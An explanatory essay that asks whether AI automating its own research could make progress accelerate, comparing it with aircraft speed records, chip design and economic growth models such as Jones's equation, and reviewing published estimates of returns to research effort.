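# Could AI speed up the development of its own successors? A comparison with technologies that depend on human engineers

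## The argument that AI could speed up its own development

Unlike most technologies, AI systems can do some of the work of improving their own technology. They now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If AI systems came to match the best human researchers at a lower price, each improvement in AI would also increase the supply of researchers working on the next one. Economists and computer scientists disagree about how much this feedback loop would speed up progress, and for how long.

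### Good's inference

The statistician I. J. Good made an early version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes explicit a step that Good left unstated. The design process has to repeat, with each system building a successor that is better at building systems than it is.

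Good also addressed an objection about cost. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that building a machine as intelligent as a man would be pointless, since people can produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no calculation for the factor of two. Bowden's objection still matters, because a machine that invents as well as the best engineer but costs a hundred times the engineer's salary would add very little to the supply of inventors.

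### The five premises

The present form of the argument asks less of the machine than Good did. The AI need not surpass people at everything, only match them at the work that improves AI or the things AI runs on. In exchange, the argument has to state several assumptions that Good left out:

1. AI systems match top human inventors in the relevant work.
2. They cost less than those inventors, and their owners can copy them.
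3. Their work yields better AI, better chips or more energy.
4. The gains outrun the rising difficulty of further gains.
5. No other input holds the whole back.

If all five hold, AI progress keeps accelerating even when nobody adds people or computers from outside.

Premise 2 is strong because AI models can be copied. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers can support. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computers now available to one leading developer could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands today. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much computing power to run as current ones, which can't be confirmed until such systems exist.

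Under Premise 3, AI might make the next model cheaper to train, find training methods that produce a more capable model, adjust the numerical weights of an existing model, or design better chips. Chan and colleagues focus on software because an improved model can be used for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

Premise 1 does not hold for aircraft. An aircraft that is faster, safer or cheaper to fly still does no engineering, so building more of them does not enlarge the team that designs the next one. As the problems in aeronautics grew harder, the field had to find more human engineers. Computer chips are an intermediate case. Better chips power better chip-design tools, as Chan and colleagues point out, so chips contribute to their own improvement, but the design work has still needed people. AI would differ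 from both if it took over a growing share of the research itself, until little or none remained for people to do.

### The terms of the argument

*AI research* is all the work of building better AI systems: ideas, code, experiments, data, training and evaluation. It includes routine work, such as cleaning up training documents, as well as inventing new kinds of neural network. All of it needs *compute*, or computing power. The same chip can help train a new model (training compute), test an idea on a small model (experimental compute) or run a finished model that writes code for the researchers (inference compute), so a company short of chips has to choose between these uses.

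*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability; it doubles when the compute needed halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, or between nine and ten doublings of efficiency. One common measure of capability is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

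*Research effort* is the combined input of human researchers, AI systems doing research, and experimental compute. A laboratory that doubles its staff but not its chips has less than doubled its research effort. *Diminishing returns* mean that each further gain takes more effort than the last, as when one doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 100 researcher-years and the next takes 150. The *returns to research effort*, written r, are the number of times the technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort (all the effort spent so far) doubles. If doubling cumulative effort brings one and a half doublings of algorithmic efficiency, r is 1.5. Returns can diminish even when r is above 1.

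A *feedback loop* occurs when a technology's output helps improve that technology, as when chips run the software used to design new chips. The term does not imply that progress accelerates. *Full automation* would mean that AI does every task in AI research at least as well as people do, at no higher cost. A developer could then do without its human researchers and progress just as fast.

A *bottleneck* is an input or task that limits the whole process because more of the other inputs cannot replace it. If every idea needs a month on a cluster of chips and the cluster is full, adding a thousand researchers, human or artificial, only makes the queue longer. *Generation time* is the time between one AI system and the improved one it helps to build. Chan and colleagues put current training runs at up to three months or more, so if each generation needs a newly trained model, there may be only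 a few generations a year.

### Three courses the loop could take

Suppose a laboratory with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips needed twelve months for its last doubling of algorithmic efficiency. It then starts using AI systems in its research, and the next doubling takes six months. How long later doublings take depends on whether each improved system adds more or less research effort than the next doubling requires. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and the first doubling with AI takes six months in every row.

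| Outcome | Each doubling, against the one before | Fourth doubling | Eighth doubling | All eight together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | same length | 6 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| Speed-up that fades | 25% longer | 11.7 months | 28.6 months | 119 months |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 20% shorter | 3.1 months | 1.3 months | 25 months |

With a one-off speed-up, the laboratory works at twice its old pace and stays there, because each new system contributes just enough to offset the greater difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues call this a knife-edge because the two forces have to balance exactly. A laboratory that kept hiring could hold a steady pace without this exact balance. When the speed-up fades, difficulty grows faster than the AI contribution, and by the fifth doubling, at 14.6 months, the laboratory is slower than it was before it used AI. *Self-sustaining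 acceleration* is progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or compute from outside the loop.

An observer would struggle to tell these courses apart early on. The second doubling takes 6, 7.5 or 4.8 months, and uncertainty about how to measure algorithmic efficiency could easily hide differences of that size. Acceleration may also stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of model training but not another. If two processes each use half the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the total falls by about half and then stops falling.

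An *intelligence explosion* is the extreme case, in which years of progress happen within months or less. Repeating the 700-fold gain of 2019 to 2026 in a single summer would count. Cunningham and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. The accelerating row in the table would meet this definition if it continued for ever, because infinitely many doublings, each 20% shorter than the last, would fit into 30 months. In practice, training a model takes more than a millisecond, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The mathematics may still describe part of the growth in capabilities.

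### Why "unquestionably" does not follow

Good draws a conclusion about the size and speed of a series of gains from a premise about what a machine can do, but that premise doesn't establish either.

Suppose an ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, far above the best human engineer, and designs a machine that scores 110. Improving on that design is harder, so the next machine scores only 115, the one after it 117.5, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none ever reaches 120, so there is no intelligence explosion. People are far behind, but by the definition of an ultraintelligent machine they were already far behind the first one. The example shows only that Good's premise allows gains to shrink like this, not that real gains would.

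In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated a stronger assumption, which *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes as the "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this assumption, the series runs 100, 110, 121 and so on without limit. The series has no timescale, however, and if each generation took ten years to build, gains of 10% would be slow progress by the standards of any modern industry.

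Cunningham and colleagues cite Good's sentence as an example of treating full automation as enough for acceleration. They reply that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some input to the loop becomes a bottleneck. Premises 4 and 5 assume that neither stops the process, and a machine's brilliance at design is not enough to establish either premise.

### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

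The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is central to much of the current debate, but it has no settled meaning. Whitfill and Cunningham surveyed its uses in a note for METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems. They write that everyone uses it to mean some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. For some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, any such feedback is enough. Some reserve the phrase for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and others for a fully autonomous process.

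Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, belongs to the last group. It uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and had used the same term for that process. Only the definition had changed, though a reader of both pieces could think that Anthropic had retreated from its claim within weeks. Cunningham records that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of the June piece, has distinguished a "maximalist" sense of the term (AI autonomously designs its successor) from a "prosaic" one (a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories).

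Researchers differ as much as companies do in what they mean by "recursive self-improvement". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. An online post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes AI systems that replace human researchers and build other AI systems from a single system that rewrites itself while keeping its memories and goals. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and concludes that the field's terms, such as "self-refine" and "self-play", conflate fundamentally different ambitions.

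People use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses, so two people can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether it has begun. One may mean only that AI helps with AI research, while the other means runaway growth. The loosest meaning is close to trivial, since Cunningham and colleagues note that it could fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. The stricter meanings also differ from each other. An AI that built its successors with no human help could still make smaller and smaller gains, and research that still involved some people could accelerate. Whitfill and Cunningham decided not to use the phrase as a technical term, and instead ask how strong the feedback is and whether it can sustain an acceleration. Their rough answer, in the September paper with seven other economists, is that the feedback cannot yet do so but appears to be strengthening.

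### The order for testing the premises

A test of the argument does better to start from premise 4, the rising difficulty of further gains, than from the ability of AI, where the argument itself starts. Records from industries where people did all the engineering already show how much additional effort each gain required. That determines how much research effort each improved AI system must add for development to speed up. Without that figure, nobody can say how good or cheap AI must be to satisfy premises 1 and 2, or whether the help AI already gives to AI research, which is the present evidence for premise 3, is large or small.

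Premise 5 comes next, because how much a shortage of experiments or data would matter depends on how much the AI researchers could otherwise have achieved. Generation time follows, since it determines whether an accelerating loop would take months or decades. Chips and energy come last. Improvements there depend on factories and power stations, so each premise has to be tested again under those conditions.

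## What progress costs when people do the engineering

To find out whether a field needs ever more engineers, an observer has to follow two quantities over the same years: how fast the technology improves, and how many people work on improving it. A steady rate of improvement proves little without the second number, because a growing workforce may be all that keeps it steady. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, set out the accounting in one line:

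*growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers*

Research productivity is the percentage growth that each researcher contributes. Suppose 1,000 engineers raise a machine's performance by 5% in a year, and twenty years later it takes 2,000 engineers to do the same. Research productivity has halved, even though the machine's performance has grown steadily throughout. Researchers in this measure are called "effective" because their number is estimated from spending. Few industries publish a count of their researchers, so Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. This treats money spent on laboratories and equipment as if it had hired people.

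### The airspeed record

Human engineers raised the world speed record for aeroplanes from 30 mph in 1903 to 440 mph in 1936, according to Time magazine. Time gave these figures in a report on a talk by George William Lewis, research director of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the US government body that later became NASA. Lewis told an audience of aeronautical engineers that aeroplanes with the wing designs of the day could go no faster than 575 mph. He had good evidence from the committee's new wind tunnel in Virginia, which could produce airflow of up to 750 mph, and he showed films taken inside it. Time's reporter concluded that man now knew "the point at which this progression must stop", but Lewis's figure applied only to existing wings.

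The obstacle was the speed of sound, about 760 mph at sea level. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so parts of the flow reach the speed of sound before the aircraft does. Shock waves then form and drag rises steeply. Propellers have the same problem at lower flight speeds, because their tips move faster than the aircraft.

Engineers got past 575 mph by changing both the engine and the wing. Jet engines need no propeller, and *The Jetmakers*, a history of the industry, says their power grew in larger steps than that of piston engines. By the late 1950s, jets had displaced rival engines. Thinner wings, and later swept-back ones, delayed the rise in drag to higher speeds. The British Gloster Meteor jet flew at just over 600 mph in November 1945. The record climbed until 1976, when an American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft reached about 2,200 mph, and nobody has broken it in the fifty years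 since.

| Period | Record at start and end | Doublings | Years per doubling | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903–1936 | 30 to 440 mph | 3.9 | 8.5 | 12 mph |
| 1936–1976 | 440 to 2,200 mph | 2.3 | 17 | 44 mph |
| 1976–2026 | 2,200 mph throughout | 0 | – | 0 |

The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* treats this record as three or four successive generations of technology. Each generation of aircraft followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then flattens near a limit. The record kept rising as long as engineers had another generation to move to. Lewis was roughly right about the aircraft he had tested, but wrong to assume that later designs would have the same limit.

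### What each generation of aircraft cost

Speed took twice as long to double after 1936 as it had before. The problems may have become harder, or fewer people may have been working on them, and telling which requires a measure of effort.

Hours of engineering work would be the best measure, and *Aircraft Airframe Cost Estimating Relationships* (Hess and Romanoff, 1987) comes close to providing it. This study from RAND, a research institute that advises the US military, used data on 34 military aircraft that first flew between 1948 and 1978 to fit equations for engineering hours, separate from the hours spent on tooling, manufacture and quality control. But the equations are meant for estimating the cost of planned aircraft, and they do not show how the engineering workforce grew from one generation to the next.

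Price data cover a longer period. In 1979 the US defence official Norman Augustine found that the cost of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910, according to *Updating Augustine's Law* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Augustine joked that by 2054 the entire defence budget would buy one aircraft. Inflation explains little of the increase. US consumer prices rose about sevenfold between 1913 and 1979, whereas a tenfold rise every 20 years compounds to about 2,000-fold over the same period.

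By this rule, the cost of a fighter would have risen 100-fold between 1936 and 1976, while the speed record rose fivefold. Each doubling of the record would then have gone with a roughly sevenfold rise in the cost of an aircraft, which would be a severe case of diminishing returns.

The sevenfold figure is too high as an estimate of the cost of speed, because air forces were also paying for other improvements. *Estimating Future Air Dominance* (2018), a paper by an Air Force cost analyst, gives stealth as the main aim of new fighters from the 1970s to the 1990s, followed by cheaper stealth, the fusion of data from many sensors, connectivity and endurance. A fighter that is harder to detect but no faster adds to the cost series but not to the speed record. RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* also names stealth as a cause, along with the demand for lighter aircraft and regulations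 that protect American industry, the environment and workers' health. The cost of complying with regulations is not evidence that ideas have become harder to find.

A 100-fold rise in the price of each aircraft could have come with a much smaller rise in total engineering effort, because air forces responded to higher prices by buying less. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Dangerous Dive in Aircraft Production* describes three decades in which performance and cost rose equally fast while NATO countries introduced fewer and fewer new types.

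Aircraft testing is a narrower but cleaner comparison. *Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons* (Fox, Boito and colleagues, 2004) found that the time and money spent on tests rose largely in line with the complexity of the aircraft. Testing still took about the same share of development costs as before, even though computer modelling had proved useful on a variety of programmes.

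Aeronautics therefore supports the general claim that better machines took more effort. It does not yield a reliable number for how much more.

### Why the record stopped

The plateau after 1976 is weaker evidence still, since a shortage of engineers was not the main cause. In a 2024 essay about language models, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that airlines came to value fuel efficiency above speed. This is largely why civil aircraft cruise well below the speed of sound. In 1973 the US aviation regulator in effect banned civil supersonic flight over land, where sonic booms would disturb people below. Some commentators blame the plateau on this ban alone, but Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, because the fastest aircraft are military and the ban never applied to them.

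Demand was weak as well. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976, and only British Airways and Air France ever bought it. Military buyers had shifted their focus from speed to stealth and sensors. With enough demand for a 3,000 mph aircraft, more engineers might have produced one.

Weak demand and rising difficulty are hard to separate, though. Customers who decline to pay for more speed are responding to its price, which is high partly because the engineering is hard. If doubling speed again had been cheap, airlines might have found a use for it.

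Plateaus are common. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers eleven measures of performance, including the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the efficiency of tractors. These measures went through 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years, so they spent about 45% of the time on a plateau. They include the altitude record for people, which has stood since 1970, but not airspeed. The most abrupt halt was in the greatest intensity of artificial light. The invention of the laser helped raise that record by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but it then stayed the same for 19 years. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, without a statistical test, and the eleven measures are not a random sample of technologies.

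The possible causes that AI Impacts lists matter more here than the averages, because an unlimited supply of cheap inventors would remove some of them and leave others untouched:

- A basic design may have reached its best form. More inventors could find the next design sooner, as aeronautical engineers did with the jet.
- Research may have moved elsewhere, as it did in the Second World War. More inventors would fill the gap directly.
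- Buyers may have lost interest, as when cheap fuel made efficient tractors less attractive. More inventors would help only if they cut the cost of the improvement.
- Physics or regulation may forbid the next step. More inventors could at best look for a way round.

### Chips, crops and drugs

Computer chips make a better test than aircraft because the industry pursued the same goal for half a century. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades, but Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

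An 18-fold rise over the roughly four decades to the mid-2010s is about four doublings, so the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the same pace. Chan and colleagues name agriculture and drug development, alongside computer hardware, as areas where a constant rate of progress has required substantially more research labour. Bloom and colleagues report finding the same pattern everywhere they looked.

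Growth stayed exponential in all of these fields even as ideas became harder to find. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to large increases in research effort, which offset falling research productivity. Increasing research effort requires more researchers, and their number grows slowly. By the figure Chan and colleagues use, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, again doubling about every ten years. They calculate that under full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand an AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. Such a workforce may not be as useful as 100 times as many people, because researchers may duplicate one another's work or find that it cannot be divided among them.

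The chip figures can also be restated as returns to research effort, r, the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Chip density doubled about 20 times in four decades. If research effort grew at a steady rate, cumulative effort doubled about four times over the same years. This rough calculation puts r at about 5, far above 1, even though chips are the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. The 18-fold fall in research productivity therefore doesn't prove that a feedback loop could never outpace the rising difficulty. That depends on how much additional research each gain in the technology makes possible, which for chips was evidently not enough for the industry to stop hiring.

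Some economists doubt that these figures are best described as falling research productivity. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, accepts that progress is getting harder if each researcher is expected to produce a constant percentage gain, but asks why that should be the benchmark. The choice of benchmark can determine whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down. Aircraft speeds rose by 12 mph a year before 1936 and by 44 mph a year over the next four decades, even though the rate at which they doubled fell by half.

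For most purposes neither reader is wrong, but percentages are the natural unit for a feedback loop. If software needs half as much computing power to run, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, whatever the absolute saving. The objection is stronger against comparisons between fields, because doublings of chip density, speed and crop yields have little else in common.

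### Technologies that already help to improve themselves

AI differs less from earlier technologies than the case of aircraft suggests. Engineers have used computers for decades to design chips and to simulate the flow of air over wings. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, such simulations have already replaced wind tunnels for many aircraft evaluations and will largely replace them as computing power grows. Aircraft engineers get this help from the computer industry, which, unlike aeronautics, has a feedback loop in which computers help engineers design the chips for later computers.

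Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a 2010 passage in which the software engineer Ramez Naam describes this loop at Intel. Teams of people and computers design Intel's processors, and faster processors let those computers run more sophisticated simulations and take over more of the work on the next design. Naam called Intel a self-improving superintelligence because no single person could do what its people and machines do together. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company became larger, as Google's did. Naam concluded that positive feedback does not always lead to runaway growth, because negative feedback sets in as well.

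Naam's example of Google shows that a loop can exist without exploding, but it is less convincing as a measure of the loop's strength. His figures are for revenue, employees and servers, which depend on the size of Google's markets as well as on how well its engineers design things, and a company can run out of customers while its technology continues to improve. The number of researchers needed for each doubling of chip density is a more relevant measure, and it supports him. Chip designers had better computers every year, yet each doubling came to require 18 times the research effort.

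The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar puzzle in 2008 about the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s the laboratory built tools for writing, linking and sharing documents, and used them to build better versions of the same tools. Hanson asked why this loop had not led to ever faster progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then debating the future of AI with him, argued that earlier loops had all improved tools and knowledge but not the human brain that used them, so past trends could not be extended to an AI able to rewrite the part of itself that does the thinking.

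Simple arithmetic explains much of Engelbart's case without reference to brains. If handling documents takes up a fifth of a design team's time, perfect tools would let the team finish in four-fifths of the time. That makes the team 25% faster, and no later version of the tools could improve on it. If machines did half the work instantly, the team would be twice as fast. At 90% it would be ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes from the last part of the work to be automated, which earlier tools did not handle.

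Vinding concludes, more generally than Naam, that people have always used the latest machines to build the next ones, and that human ingenuity is one component in a large system of tools. Computer programs already make calculations that no person could, so superhuman abilities have long contributed to the design of better computers. This has produced continued growth but no explosion. On this view, AI that designs AI extends a familiar process.

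Vinding also doubts that software engineers are the main bottleneck. He argues that even a million times as many agents writing better software would soon run short of something else, such as hardware or energy, and that expanding the supply of those would require advancing the whole economy. He therefore thinks that whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can. He grants that world economic growth has accelerated sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends, particularly in hardware, give some reason to doubt that it will do so again.

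Chan and colleagues accept that such loops are old, but reply that AI may take over more of the work, so that each advance in software would speed up a larger part of the process that produces the next. In Naam's account of Intel, computers assisted the hundreds of people who worked on each chip design. If AI did all of those people's work, improving the AI would improve the entire design team.

This answers the claim that old loops are a reliable guide, since a loop that runs through a fifth of the work behaves very differently from one that runs through all of it. It answers the claim about hardware and energy less well, because a shortage of either could end an acceleration well after it had begun. Vinding's argument includes no estimate of how far software might advance first. Chan and colleagues write only that the share of work "may" be the difference, and they acknowledge that nobody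 has data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate. We can't estimate how far software might advance from earlier technologies, because none of them took over enough of its own development.

### The airspeed chart as a forecast for AI

In May 2024 Narayanan posted a chart of airspeed records to suggest that AI might be heading for a plateau. His essay with Kapoor gives a fuller argument about "scaling", by which they mean training larger models on more data with more compute. Besides aircraft, they cite the clock speed of computer processors, which stopped rising in the 2000s after manufacturers decided that a faster clock cost too much and no longer did much for overall performance. In both cases a long trend ended suddenly, and they write that "the trendline itself contains no clue that it is about to plateau".

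Narayanan and Kapoor gave two main reasons for expecting the same of language models. Developers had already used the readily available training data, and getting more would become increasingly expensive. Customers also wanted cheaper models rather than larger ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, sold for a quarter of the price of GPT-4 and was similar or better in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor thought scaling might continue for "a couple of orders of magnitude" or might already be over, depending ultimately on a business decision. They were more confident that scaling alone would not lead to artificial general intelligence, giving it "virtually no chance".

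AI capabilities have kept improving since Narayanan's post, so the airspeed chart was not a sign that progress was about to stop in 2024. The entire 16-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 came after the post. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only tasks that take a few seconds.

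The narrower claim about scaling is harder to judge, because the index measures what a model can do, not how its developer achieved it. Developers added other methods, such as inference scaling, in which a model uses more compute on each problem, for instance by working through intermediate steps before it answers. A few months after the first essay, when news reports had persuaded much of the industry that making models larger no longer brought worthwhile gains, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to declare model scaling over. They also made a considerably better forecast than the chart, predicting that inference scaling would bring rapid but uneven gains in the short term, with mathematics and programming ahead of writing and translation.

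The change of method resembles the one in aviation after 1936, when engineers facing the limit of one design moved to another. It also shows how much judgments of progress depend on the choice of measure, which *Scaling Laws and Likely Limits to AI* treats as a basic difficulty for such historical comparisons. Someone who followed clock speeds in the 2000s would have concluded that progress in processors was over, while the number of components on a chip kept doubling. The airspeed chart is also limited as a guide to AI because people made every improvement it records, so it doesn't show what happens to a trend when the technology starts doing some of the research.

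## When research done by AI accelerates and when it fades

Economists have a standard equation for progress in technologies whose ideas become harder to find. They wrote it for human researchers, and replacing those researchers with AI systems changes one term. Whether progress then speeds up or fades depends on how much additional researchers help and how quickly the remaining ideas become harder to find.

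### Progress with human researchers

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995:

*Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)*

The caret marks a power, so L^λ is L raised to the power λ. The symbols have these meanings in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

- *A* is the level of the technology.
- *Ȧ*, read "A-dot", is the speed at which A rises.
- *L* is labour, the number of researchers at work.
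- *δ* (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. It sets the overall pace and stays constant.
- *λ* (lambda) is how much additional researchers help. It is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. With λ at 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast.
- *β* (beta) is how quickly ideas become harder to find. It is greater than 0. With β at 0.4, the percentage growth that a fixed workforce achieves falls by about a quarter each time A doubles.

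Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

*Ȧ/A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)*

The last term shrinks as A rises, so percentage growth slows if the workforce stays fixed. Bloom and colleagues measured this decline for computer chips. To keep growth steady, an employer has to add researchers fast enough for L^λ to rise in proportion to A^β. The workforce must therefore double β/λ times for every doubling of the technology. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, that is two-thirds of a doubling, or 59% more researchers each time.

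Jones suggested that human societies had met this need indirectly. Better technology supported a larger population, and the growing population kept technology advancing.

### Progress with AI researchers

Suppose that AI systems can do all of this research as well as people. The number of researchers then depends on how many AI systems the available computers can run:

*L = C × A*

C is the compute that the laboratory devotes to running the AI researchers, and A is now the efficiency with which they use it. A is therefore the technology that the researchers are improving, and it also determines how many of them there are.

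Putting C × A in place of L gives:

*Ȧ = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)*

Dividing by A again gives the growth rate:

*Ȧ/A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)*

With compute fixed, only the last term changes. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, progress fades. In this model r, the returns to research effort, is λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is greater than 1.

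The threshold is 1 because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce, while steady progress requires 1/r doublings of the workforce. If r is 1.5, the laboratory needs only two-thirds of a doubling, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.75, it needs one and a third, so progress slows because the extra AI researchers are too few to offset the harder problems.

More compute speeds up research but does not change this balance. If a laboratory doubled C once, it would work 2^λ times as fast from then on, but r would stay the same.

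*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r differently, for the whole exponent 1+λ−β rather than for λ/β. Both quantities exceed 1 only when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. Their values are not interchangeable, however. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.5.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes six months in every case. With a fixed human workforce, each later doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With AI labour and fixed compute, it takes 2^(β−λ) times as long.

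| Who does the research | β | r | Each doubling, against the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human workforce | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.32 times as long | 6 years | about 23 years |
| AI, fixed compute | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 times as long | 1.7 months | about 35 months |
| Fixed human workforce | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.74 times as long | 74 years | about 172 years |
| AI, fixed compute | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 times as long | 21 months | about 10 years |

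When β is 0.4, progress slows without AI labour but accelerates with it. When β is 0.8, progress slows even with AI labour, but ten doublings take about 10 years instead of the 172 they would take without it, so a loop that fades can still be very useful to the laboratory that runs it.

Under Jones's equation, any acceleration that lasts forever reaches infinity in finite time, in this case after about 46 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a counterexample, Ȧ = A × log A, in which A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. Such growth might occur if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Only a narrow range of equations behaves like this, and a small amount of duplicated work could push growth out of that range.

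Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold in a different way. His "reproduction number" compares how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how quickly that research becomes harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. A company could therefore make rapid progress by hiring people and buying chips while its number stayed below 1, or pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration. Burtsev also finds that several companies could pass the threshold together by learning from one another's improvements, even if none would do so alone.

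### Estimating r from past software

No laboratory has fully automated its research, so estimates of r come from years when people did the work. If efficiency and research effort both grew at steady rates over those years, then λ times the growth of effort must have equalled β times the growth of efficiency. Rearranging gives a simple rule:

*r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort*

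If efficiency doubled every nine months and the number of researchers doubled every twelve, r would be 12/9, or about 1.3. The method does not require separate values for λ and β.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the published estimates of r. The earliest, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho in 2024, is 0.83 for computer chess. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) lists estimates from Epoch AI for other kinds of software: 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, and 3.5 for problem solvers. These figures are useful as history, but none comes from language models, which now help with AI research.

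Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave language models the most weight in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had found that the efficiency of training such models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A separate informal analysis found that the amount of text a model could process per dollar had doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021. Eth and Davidson considered the training figure too slow because it left out improvements made after the main training run, and the price figure too fast because it included cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for the efficiency of both training and running a model, and concluded that software had probably improved faster than the number of human researchers had grown. After allowing for limited compute for experiments,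 they thought r was between 0.5 and 2.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also in 2025, started from image recognition and adjusted for gains in capability and limits on experiments. Their central estimate was 1.2. In the same year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied three subfields of AI and obtained central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. They measured research effort by counting the different authors who had published in each subfield.

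| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several kinds of software | none given | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | image recognition, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% credible intervals, while Eth and Davidson's is a judgement about what is reasonable. Still, only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill's interval for their remaining subfield runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

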